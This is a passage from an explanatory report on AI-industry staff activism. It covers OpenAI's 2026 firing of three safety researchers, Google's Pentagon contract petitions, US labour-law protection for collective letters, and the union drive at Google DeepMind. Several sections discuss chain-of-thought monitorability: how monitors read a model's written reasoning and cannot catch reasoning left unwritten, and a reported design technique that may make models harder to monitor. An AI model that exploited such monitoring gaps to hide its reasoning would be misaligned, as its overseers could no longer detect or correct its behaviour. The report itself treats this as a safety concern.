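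The two employees' concern had reached people who could act on it but did not prevent the breach. What happened to the employees afterwards is not public. Their claim was a better test of judgement than anything in the petition because it concerned a particular system and events could prove it wrong, whereas hardly anything could prove that the world will never need the option to slow down.

### Three dismissals

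News of the dismissals came out on 1 October, and CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the company's explanation the same day. A week later the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published an open letter. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* describes their work and answers the allegations they had heard.

Tomek Korbak worked on monitorability, which is whether people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. He had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy and helped look for the cause of a drop in monitorability in its Astra-class models. When OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face breach, he became its technical point of contact.

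Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. According to his account in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company told him this orally and put nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, nobody at OpenAI had handled an investigation like this before, the company was still developing its policies as the work went on, and he had made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time.

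Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The letter also credits her with coining the term "pacing", which the petition popularized. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email.

She replies that she had permission. She says the executive had delegated the account to her for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own and didn't show whose they were. She says that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. Emails and IT tickets should be able to confirm or refute most of this, though OpenAI presumably holds them.

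Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for signs of misalignment. At OpenAI he worked on alignment evaluations and monitorability, and he took part in the Hugging Face investigation. He was also trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable.

The letter doesn't state the reason OpenAI gave him. It defends his contacts with people outside the company, saying he coordinated the work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni has said he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

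The three also deny being the source for a 1 September article in The Information about a technique behind Astra that might make it harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

### OpenAI's case

OpenAI says its investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. It called the result a breach of trust and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It denies that the firings "were about safety concerns or speaking out" and has not linked them to the Hugging Face incident or to contact with METR.

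According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin reports that OpenAI checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the non-profit Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

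If those suspicions were correct, OpenAI would have a serious case. The design of an unreleased model is valuable to competitors and foreign governments. A company can agree to share some information with an assessor and still object when employees privately message other information to an outsider, however good their motives. It may also be unable to publish its evidence without revealing the secrets it wants to protect. OpenAI also hadn't punished its staff for endorsing the petition. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and the person who held that title in July had also signed the petition.

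The evidence made public so far is much weaker than that. People who use Signal for privacy often set messages to disappear, so the setting is little evidence of what anyone wrote. Once the messages are gone, neither the company nor the employees can use them to show whether the employees leaked anything or only discussed published research.

OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks each person mishandled, who received it, or which rule each broke. It is also unclear whether those rules were in writing at the time, and whether other employees had done similar things and kept their jobs. The last question matters most for Korbak, whose work required close contact with outsiders while the company was still deciding how that contact should happen.

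Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, could point to a memo that had annoyed management. Korbak and colleagues don't identify a comparable objection in their letter. They say more broadly that they were doing safety work in the way OpenAI had until then encouraged, and that the company punished conduct it had considered normal a month earlier. If so, the dismissals were unfair and might well discourage others from speaking, but they would count as retaliation only if OpenAI acted partly because of a concern one of the three had raised.

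### The letter of 8 October

The three sent their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which all have some responsibility for overseeing safety at the company. They asked OpenAI to circulate the letter internally and made three recommendations.

The three dismissed employees wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company. Altman had publicly committed on 12 September to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see.

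That fear has mostly not come true. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The letter may have made it more embarrassing to drop METR, but Altman made his promise before the dismissals, and politicians were pressing him too. On 9 September, Blumenthal had asked whether OpenAI had restricted information during an independent audit by METR and Redwood.

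They recommended that OpenAI and other companies not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability for as long as safety depends on it. They quoted Pachocki, who had called chain-of-thought monitorability "fragile" and said it was getting worse. The new monitors that OpenAI described in October are useful, but they don't meet this request, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't do much with reasoning the model never writes down. Giving up a more capable design because it is harder to monitor would also be a bigger sacrifice for a company than installing a better monitor, particularly if its competitors went ahead. For this reason, Balesni had been seeking commitments from several companies at once.

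The remaining recommendation was that OpenAI publicly reaffirm that employees can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and explain clearly how they may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI's statement the next day that it had not fired anyone for speaking out partly provides that reaffirmation. The statement doesn't specify which documents a researcher can discuss with METR, or whether she can do so on Signal.

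### Responses from Congress and from colleagues

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Constantin says the letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. The lawmakers asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

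These are the right questions, but a letter from individual members of Congress can't compel a company to answer them, and even a reply may leave things out. The lawmakers noted that OpenAI did not mention the two employees who had warned about monitoring in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

Wang urged the remaining staff to take a stand, saying that otherwise more dismissals would probably follow. Forlini describes continuing argument inside the company. If the staff took any joint action over the dismissals, it attracted little public attention and was nothing like the revolt of November 2023.

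There are several possible reasons for the silence in 2026, and the silence alone does not show which ones apply. In 2023 Microsoft was offering employees jobs, and a share sale that affected most of them was at risk. In 2026 a colleague who wanted to defend the three would first have had to decide whether they had leaked anything, and OpenAI had not published the evidence. The dismissals may also have frightened the people most likely to organise a protest, as the three claimed. Or many colleagues may have known more than outsiders did and thought the company was right.

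### A dismissed executive and a public resignation

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute over the safety executive it dismissed in January 2026. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow ChatGPT to produce erotica. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, which she denies. As with the October dismissals, the stated reason was unrelated to safety.

Her case is easier to describe as possible retaliation, because she had opposed a specific decision and lost her job within weeks. But the company's stated reason, that she mistreated a colleague, is also easier to separate from her safety work, and if she did so, her opposition to the product would be no defence. Korbak and Balesni's safety work itself involved sharing information with outsiders. Someone could sincerely see the same conversation as good safety practice or as a breach of policy, depending on what was said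 and what the rules allowed.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had signed the petition by name, instead resigned publicly in September 2026. His warning reached Congress within weeks. In Hirschman's terms, he combined exit with voice. Because he chose to leave, there is no dismissal to dispute, and the company could not dismiss him for what he said next. But he gave up his position to get that freedom, so his case does not show what would happen to another Anthropic employee who raised the same concerns and tried to stay.

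One resignation got a hearing in Congress, and the petition got public support from at least one member. Unlike a three-paragraph statement, a former employee can describe what he saw and answer questions. Legislators may also take him more seriously for giving up a job at a leading AI company, although this is evidence that he is sincere, not that he is right.

### Hundreds of signers and a few specialists

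OpenAI apparently punished nobody for signing the petition, but in the same year it dismissed at least four people who worked on safety. Three of them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, had signed, and their names were on the list from the first day. Signing gave them no general protection, so these events don't show that staff are safe when they act in numbers and in danger only when they stand out.

OpenAI had helped with the wording and its chief scientist had signed, so the signers also weren't defying their employer. A manager who punished a junior researcher for signing would have looked absurd. This is a very clear case of a large letter forming where signing was already safe. Meta's signers provide a slightly better test of whether staff will sign when it is risky, because Zuckerberg rejected their view, but even they had senior support and were asking the government to act.

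The dismissals don't establish that specialists are at greater risk because of the concerns they raise. People who investigate security failures handle more sensitive information than most employees and talk to more outsiders, so they have more opportunities to break the rules by accident. They also have more opportunities to discover something management would prefer to keep quiet. Either would lead to more dismissals among specialists than among other staff.

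The size of the risk depends on which group the three dismissed employees are compared with. They were less than 1 percent of the 394 signers. If OpenAI dismissed 1 percent of its employees in an ordinary quarter, about four people in a group that size would lose their jobs without anyone suspecting retaliation. But if only 20 employees worked closely with outside safety organisations, the three would be 15 percent of that group, and the other 17 would have good reason to worry. OpenAI has not said how many such employees it has.

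The contrast suggests that an employer's support for a general statement about safety is a poor guide to how it will treat specific safety work. OpenAI could sincerely endorse a petition about pacing while dismissing the person who coined the term.

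## Staff petitions at Google and SpaceX, and what US labour law protects

For years, Google employees have written to their chief executive asking the company to refuse certain contracts, and so turn away paying customers. *Pacing the Frontier*, by contrast, asked nothing of its signers' employers. One of the Google letters helped end a military contract in 2018. Another reached the chief executive in April 2026, hours before news broke that Google had signed the deal the letter opposed.

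### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. When staff learned in 2018 that Google was working on it, they wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy against ever building warfare technology. About 4,000 people signed and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. That June, Google announced it would not renew the contract, which ran out in March 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. According to Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Google dropped a bid for a $10 billion contract later in 2018 because of those principles.

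Few staff petitions at a technology company have achieved as much, but the Maven contract that Google gave up was worth only a few million dollars. Palantir took over the work, so the petition probably had little effect on what the Pentagon did. Google's withdrawal may still have been enough for signers who mainly objected to their own part in the work.

### Two letters in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI, which were also negotiating with the Pentagon, published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse the same demands, as Anthropic had.

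The signers thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* quotes their letter as saying, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." The organisers verified each signature but let people withhold their names. Axios counted just over 200 signers early on, and the total reached about 800 from Google and 100 from OpenAI, according to The Next Web. That was more than 1 percent of OpenAI's staff and about 0.4 percent of the nearly 200,000 people at Google's parent company, Alphabet. A second letter, from unions and campaign groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, made a similar demand and asked for openness about contracts with immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

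The joint letter could show staff where their counterparts stood, but it couldn't bind the executives who sign contracts. When Anthropic held out, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk", and OpenAI signed a deal within hours. The reaction to that deal seems to have achieved more than the letter. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after staff dissent, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation, Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

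In April, more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They argued that Google cannot see how anyone uses its AI on a classified network, because such networks are cut off from the public internet. A third of the signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Hours after the letter appeared, The Information reported that Google had signed a deal with the Pentagon, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The deal allows the Pentagon to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose".

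The letter's organisers, cited by L'Orient Today, said Google had proposed wording to prevent domestic mass surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. The final contract states that Google's AI "should not be used for" these purposes, but experts told Nolan that this does not legally bind the Pentagon. One legal researcher also read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses by the government.

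The signers' technical point that Google would be unable to check how the military uses its models therefore looks sound. It is harder to judge whether the military will misuse them, because the secrecy the signers complained about would also hide the evidence. Whether Google should do military work at all is partly a question of values, which later events cannot settle.

### Why Google gave way once and not again

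A much smaller share of the workforce signed in 2026 than in 2018. Alphabet had about 85,000 employees in early 2018, so 4,000 signatures were nearly 5 percent of the workforce. The April 2026 letter had around 1,000 signatures by early May, or about 0.5 percent. But the earlier letter gathered names over several weeks, while in 2026 many employees had not heard of the deal. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, told Nolan that Google had never clearly announced the negotiations or the contract.

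Organising had also become harder. An engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In February, Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the Pentagon's demands in a staff discussion channel, noted who reacted with a heart, and approached those people privately. About 250 colleagues signed his petition to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, within a day or two. Staff could still organise quickly, but this method mostly reached people who already read the channel.

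Current and former employees also blame layoffs. Google announced 12,000 job cuts in 2023, and workers who fear for their jobs have less leverage over the company. Layoffs seem to be only part of the explanation, however. In June 2020, well before those cuts, staff asked Google to stop selling technology to the police, and the company refused (Fortune, 2020).

How much Google stood to lose by giving in to staff probably matters more. Ending Maven meant losing one small contract. Conceding in 2020 would have meant refusing to sell ordinary products to a whole class of customers. In 2026, Google would have had to give up a share of a market worth tens of billions of dollars and risk the treatment Anthropic had received. It would also have been nearly alone, since most of its competitors had accepted similar terms. The two letters differed in too many ways to isolate any one explanation, but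 all three outcomes are consistent with Google having more to lose each time.

The 2018 victory also turned out to be reversible. In February 2025 Google removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. The company had made that promise under pressure, but it had no contract with its staff and did not need their consent to withdraw it. (Restoring the pledge is one aim of the union claim at Google DeepMind in London.)

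Still, the Maven protest had some effect eight years later. A New York Times report quoted by Turner said that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google in March 2026 because it had dropped a contract after staff protests. Their doubts grew when Google researchers, including Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. A customer who expects trouble from a supplier's staff may look elsewhere, which gives staff some influence even if management disagrees with them. These doubts may equally have made Google's executives keener to prove that they were reliable.

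Turner, by contrast, thought management would not mind losing 100 research engineers but might mind losing ten people it could not easily replace, or just Dean, who had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, referred him to senior policy staff, who as far as Turner knows never evaluated the proposal.

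The theory remains untested, because nobody that valuable is publicly known to have threatened to leave before Google signed. Dean left by early August, but nothing public connects his departure with the deal. Turner himself resigned after the signing. So did a Google director in June (Collins (2026), *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*) and, in October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had signed the April letter (Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). If they had jointly said in March that they would leave, Google would at least have had to consider losing them while it could still refuse the deal.

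### What happened to people who did more than sign

There is no public record of Google dismissing anyone merely for signing these letters. Employees who organised protests or disrupted work faced a greater risk of dismissal.

In November 2019, Google dismissed four engineers who had been active in staff campaigns, including some against its work for the US border agency. Google said the four had searched for and shared colleagues' documents in breach of its data rules. The engineers said they had been organising, and that Google had tightened the rules to catch them. A few weeks later, Google dismissed a fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers, who had written a browser pop-up telling colleagues they had a right to take part in protected concerted activity. Google said she had misused her access to a security tool.

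Officials at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the main US labour law, issued a complaint about some of the dismissals a year later and then widened it. The case ended in a private settlement, so no judge decided whether the data rules were the real reason for the dismissals. As at OpenAI in 2026, the employer cited its information rules, while the workers drew attention to what they had been doing when it enforced them.

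Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In late 2020 her managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names from it. She set conditions, including an explanation of who had reviewed the paper and how, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, citing an email she had sent to colleagues that it considered unfit for a manager. Gebru says Google fired her.

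Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 outsiders signed a letter supporting Gebru. Pichai apologised for the distrust the episode had caused, and the company changed some of its procedures for research and staff departures, but Gebru did not return. Two months later, Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her own emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential documents outside the company. The staff letter got Gebru's case heard by Google's leadership, but she had needed protection before she left.

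The largest group of dismissals followed a protest over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to Israeli public bodies (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). On 16 April 2024, employees occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and California, including the office of the head of its cloud business. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 50 in all. It said they had all taken part in disrupting work, while the organisers said some had only been bystanders.

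Signing a petition does not disrupt work, but occupying part of a workplace stops other people from using it. An employer that tolerates petitions and punishes occupations is therefore not necessarily retaliating against an opinion. US law also treats the two differently. In 1939 the Supreme Court held that a company could dismiss workers who had seized its factory, even though the company had itself broken labour law. The NLRB has since protected some short, peaceful stoppages on an employer's premises, but occupying an executive's office until the police arrive is unlikely to be protected. An employee punished for an occupation they only watched would have a much better case.

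### What Section 7 covers

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees whether or not they have a union. It gives them a right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", and the Act forbids employers from punishing them for doing so. Both phrases have specific legal meanings.

An activity is *concerted* if employees act together, or if one employee acts with the authority of others, tries to start group action or takes a shared complaint to management. An engineer who asks her colleagues to join her in complaining about their workload may therefore be protected even if none of them joins.

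To meet the *mutual aid or protection* requirement, employees must be trying to improve their pay, conditions or position as employees, or those of other workers. The Supreme Court read this broadly in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), protecting workers who distributed a newsletter about minimum-wage politics, but it added that some causes are too remote from employees' interests to count. *Google workers hit back at CEO over layoffs* (Solon, 2023) describes a petition about layoffs that almost 1,400 Alphabet staff signed in 2023. The petition is an easy case because it asked for better treatment of the people losing their jobs. The letters about Maven and the Pentagon are much harder to fit within the requirement because they mainly concern what customers would do with Google's products.

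The Act also excludes *supervisors*, meaning people with authority to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or direct other employees, or to effectively recommend such steps, using their own judgement. The courts exclude *managers* too, meaning people who make company policy or have real discretion in carrying it out. A job title alone doesn't decide whether someone is excluded, but the directors and vice-presidents who made the April 2026 letter look weighty were probably its least protected signers. Gebru, who managed a team, would also have had difficulty using the Act.

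Finally, employees can lose protection by publicly attacking their employer's product. The rule comes from a 1953 case in which the Supreme Court held that a television station could dismiss technicians for disloyalty. During a labour dispute, they had handed out leaflets that called the station's programmes second-rate but didn't mention the dispute. Criticism is safer if it makes its connection to a labour dispute clear and is not recklessly or maliciously false.

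A public warning may be unprotected even when it is tied to working conditions. Workers at a sandwich chain in Minnesota put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating food made by sick staff, because employees had no paid sick leave. The NLRB considered the posters protected, but a federal appeals court disagreed in 2017, calling them a disloyal attack on the product. The posters are uncomfortably similar to a public warning about an AI model, since the workers were telling customers about a possible danger that arose from how the company treated its staff.

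### Five researchers and a letter

Suppose five researchers at an American AI developer circulate a letter among their colleagues and send it to management. They say in it that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon and that the company should delay the model's release. The company fires all five.

They clearly acted together, so their activity was concerted. The difficulty is its purpose, because the letter is about danger to the public and contains nothing about the researchers' own work. In 2004 the NLRB held that two nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home to a state hotline were not protected, because they had acted for the patients rather than for themselves or their colleagues. The researchers would probably lose on the same reasoning, and 500 more signatures would not help.

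A different letter from the same five people might be protected. Suppose they also write that the company has halved the time for testing, that they are working nights to finish, and that they fear punishment for recording a failed test. They ask for two more testers and a promise that nobody will suffer for an honest result. Workload, staffing and discipline are working conditions, even though better tests would also benefit the public. Three years after the decision about the heat, the NLRB took this view in the case of a Nevada nurse who had publicly criticised staffing levels. The link to working conditions has to be genuine. If a lawyer only added a sentence about long hours at the end, the company could still argue that the letter was really about the model.

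If one of the five leads the team and decides who is hired or disciplined, the company can probably dismiss her without breaking this law, although the other four may remain protected. If another sets the company's policy on releasing models, the company could argue that he is a manager and so also unprotected. The Act therefore often excludes the people who know most about a release decision.

Legal protection also depends on the audience. A letter to management is unlikely to be seen as disloyal. If the five instead posted a warning telling customers not to use the company's models, without mentioning testing hours or staffing, they would be in much the same position as the television technicians. Mentioning the dispute would improve their chances, but a court could still side with the company, as in the sandwich case.

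If the staff also attach confidential test results, the company can say that it dismissed them for the disclosure, and it wins if it proves that it would have dismissed them for that alone.

Legal protection depends little on whether the employees were right about the model. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court protected workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop, and held that it was irrelevant whether walking out was reasonable. Employees generally keep their protection if they make an honest mistake, though they can lose it by saying something they know is false. They therefore don't have to prove a danger before discussing it, but Section 7 provides no way to tell sound warnings from unsound ones.

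Whistleblower statutes might cover some letters about public danger that Section 7 does not. A researcher who knows this might write about both the danger and the working conditions, as long as both claims are true.

### The SpaceX letter

Even workers with a good claim under Section 7 cannot sue under it themselves. They must file a charge with the NLRB, normally within six months, and the board's general counsel, a presidential appointee, decides whether it goes forward.

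In June 2022, employees at the rocket company SpaceX circulated an open letter about its chief executive, Elon Musk. They called his public behaviour "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment for us" (quoted in Stephens, 2026, *NLRB drops claim SpaceX engineers were fired for Musk-critical open letter*). They asked the company to distance itself from his online comments, some of them sexual, and to reaffirm its policies on harassment. SpaceX soon dismissed eight of the people who had drafted and distributed the letter. They were easy to identify because they had asked others to join. The company's president told staff that the letter had made some colleagues feel pressured to sign.

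The eight filed charges, and in January 2024 NLRB officials issued a complaint alleging that SpaceX had retaliated against protected concerted activity. The law firm Proskauer notes that officials issue such a complaint only when a preliminary investigation finds merit in the charge. SpaceX said it had dismissed the engineers for breaking company policies. Harassment at work is plainly a working condition, so the engineers' protest was much more closely linked to their own interests than a staff letter about a dangerous model would be.

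SpaceX also challenged the NLRB itself, arguing that the board's members and judges are unconstitutionally protected from removal by the president, and that one agency should not investigate, make rules and decide cases. In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court upheld orders halting the board's proceedings because it thought the removal protections were probably unconstitutional.

The case ended on a different argument, SpaceX's claim that it belonged under the Railway Labor Act, a separate law for railways and airlines. The NLRB's general counsel under President Biden had rejected this claim, but her successor under President Trump asked the agency that administers that law for its opinion. The agency replied in January 2026 that space transport includes air travel. The NLRB dismissed the engineers' case on 9 February, and Bloomberg's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s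 SpaceX* (2026) took the dismissal as a sign that the board would leave the company alone in future. In June the Fifth Circuit also dismissed SpaceX's appeal in the constitutional case, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Tosses SpaceX Appeal in NLRB Suit After NMB Jurisdiction Decision* (2026). Similar challenges by other employers continue elsewhere.

After more than three and a half years, nobody had ruled on whether the letter was protected. Most AI developers could not plausibly claim to be airlines, but they could challenge the board's structure. A change of president can also affect how vigorously the board pursues a case.

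The eight engineers still have a separate lawsuit, filed in 2024, which alleges that Musk ordered the dismissals. SpaceX denies the allegations. It tried to send the case to private arbitration under agreements the engineers had signed, but another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, refused on 10 November 2026 (Brittain, 2026, *SpaceX must face sex-bias claims after appeals court rejects arbitration request*). The engineers could stay in court because a federal law exempts sexual harassment disputes from such agreements. Researchers dismissed over a letter about AI risk would not have that exemption unless their case also involved sexual harassment.

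A former engineer at xAI, Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, also sued in 2026, saying the company had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). If his account is accurate, objecting at Musk's companies was risky both for a person who did it alone and for the organisers of a group letter.

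### Amazon's settlement

Two Amazon designers, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, got a better result from the same law. They had helped lead a staff campaign on climate change. Early in the pandemic they also criticised safety in Amazon's warehouses and invited colleagues to hear from warehouse workers. Amazon dismissed them in April 2020, saying they had repeatedly broken its internal policies.

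NLRB officials found merit in their complaint a year later. Amazon settled in September 2021, shortly before a scheduled hearing, and agreed to pay their lost wages and to post notices telling staff that it could not dismiss them for organising. The two did not return to the company.

Cunningham and Costa were not warehouse workers, but Section 7 covers employees who help other employees. Their climate campaign alone would have been a weaker basis for a claim, as would a letter about a dangerous model. The NLRB was also willing to take up their case, and Amazon settled within 17 months of dismissing them, whereas SpaceX fought until the board withdrew. Because Amazon settled, the case doesn't show whether the NLRB or a court would have ruled in their favour.

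The usual remedies would also do little to deter a rich AI developer. The NLRB can order an employer to reinstate a worker and pay her lost earnings, but it deducts what she earned elsewhere and cannot impose punitive damages. A researcher on $400,000 a year who found an equally well-paid job after three months would be owed about $100,000 in salary, and perhaps compensation for lost shares. A company that badly wanted to stop her organising might be willing to pay that.

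## The union drive at Google DeepMind in London

US labour law gives little protection to staff who write a letter about how customers use an AI model, and management can ignore the letter. Some Google employees in Britain are trying a more permanent channel. Since May 2026, two unions have sought recognition at Google DeepMind's London headquarters. Recognition would make DeepMind the first leading AI developer with a recognised union. The campaign began with objections to military contracts, but British law can force an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holiday.

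### From a staff letter to a union claim

In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5 percent of the division, signed a letter urging it to end its contracts with military organisations, according to *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*. Nine months later Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) reports that WIRED traces the union drive to that decision.

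The two unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), already had members at Google. They had campaigned for recognition across its British offices over more ordinary grievances. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists the 2023 layoffs, repeated reorganisations, pay and disciplinary procedures. The new claim covered only DeepMind.

Staff wrote to management on 5 May 2026, about a week after Google signed its classified deal with the Pentagon. The CWU announced that 98 percent had voted for the bid, but only its own members at DeepMind took part, and it did not say how many there were. With 50 members, 49 votes would be enough for 98 percent. Some headlines said that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise, including *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The article itself makes clear that the wider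 staff had held no vote, as Google also said in its reply.

The employees want Google to stop letting the US and Israeli militaries use its AI, and to restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. One researcher told Nolan that a union might win staff a role in ethics reviews or in decisions about releasing models, or even a seat on the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

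Google took the full ten working days it had to answer. Its letter of 19 May rejected recognition but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). That opened a 20-working-day negotiation period, which the two sides could extend (Muvija M, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026).

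The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the talks to its HR and labour relations staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". If he is right, the talks did not bring the objection to military work to anyone who could cancel a contract. Google says it acted in good faith throughout.

On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that decides disputed recognition claims. The organisers expected a ballot within months, and emailed all UK staff the same day to urge them to vote.

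Reports differ on how many people the claim covers. WIRED gives about 1,000 people in product-focused roles, and the CWU says more than 1,000. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200, which may be the headcount of the whole London office. The CAC will settle the number if the two sides can't agree on which jobs to include.

Steinhorn's 1 December article describes the vote as "upcoming", but neither the CAC nor Google has announced a ballot, and the CAC has several decisions to make before it can order one. The article's publisher, The Worker Agency, works for labour campaigns.

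### How a union wins recognition in Britain

An employer can recognise a union voluntarily at any time. If it refuses, or if talks fail, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), provided the employer has at least 21 workers. The union uses the CAC's form, *Application under Part 1 of Schedule A1* (2026), to ask it to decide whether the proposed *bargaining unit* (the group of workers for whom the union would negotiate) is appropriate and whether most workers in it support the union.

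The CAC first decides whether to accept the application. It can do so only if at least 10 percent of the workers in the proposed unit belong to the union. Until April 2026 the union also had to show that a majority would probably favour recognition. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed that requirement and allows ministers to lower the membership threshold to as little as 2 percent.

Next the two sides try to agree on the bargaining unit, and if they can't, the CAC decides. This can take time. The CWU branch organising DeepMind also represents British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. According to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026), the parties there could not agree on whether to include managers, and the CAC scheduled a hearing. A similar argument at DeepMind would matter because experienced researchers often lead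 teams. Unlike US labour law, which excludes supervisors, British law doesn't automatically exclude them, but the CAC must choose a unit that is compatible with effective management.

The CAC then tests support for the union. If more than half the unit already belongs to the union, the CAC can order recognition without a vote, although it may still hold one, for example to help industrial relations. Otherwise the workers vote in a secret ballot. A union used to need a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40 percent of the whole unit, but the 2025 Act removed the 40 percent rule. If 300 people in a unit of 1,000 voted for the union and 200 voted against, the union would now win. Under the old rule it would have lost, because 300 is only 30 percent of the unit.

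A union that loses normally cannot apply again for the same workers for three years. Even an unsuccessful application can take more than a year. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared in June 2026 that the union was not entitled to recognition.

Unlike most staff petitions, the procedure lets employees support a union without giving Google their names. The CAC can check union membership by comparing the union's list with the employer's in confidence and reporting only the totals, and the ballot is secret. Employees who would support a union only if many others did can therefore vote for one without going first. The organisers take more risk because they have to recruit members. Two of them told Steinhorn anonymously that they had taken inspiration from a Serbian student movement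 with no public leaders. That approach should make it harder for an employer to single anyone out.

Recruiting has also become easier. Since 30 October, unions have had a legal right of access to workplaces, and employers that keep refusing access can be fined up to £500,000, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). Google has agreed to let a third union, Prospect, speak to its UK staff. Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI, and it could compete with the other two unions for members.

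### What Google would have to discuss

If the unions win recognition, they and Google will have to agree on how to bargain. If they can't agree, the CAC can impose a bargaining procedure that the courts will enforce. But by law that procedure covers only pay, hours and holiday, so it would not oblige Google to discuss the Pentagon contract, the pledge on weapons or an ethics body.

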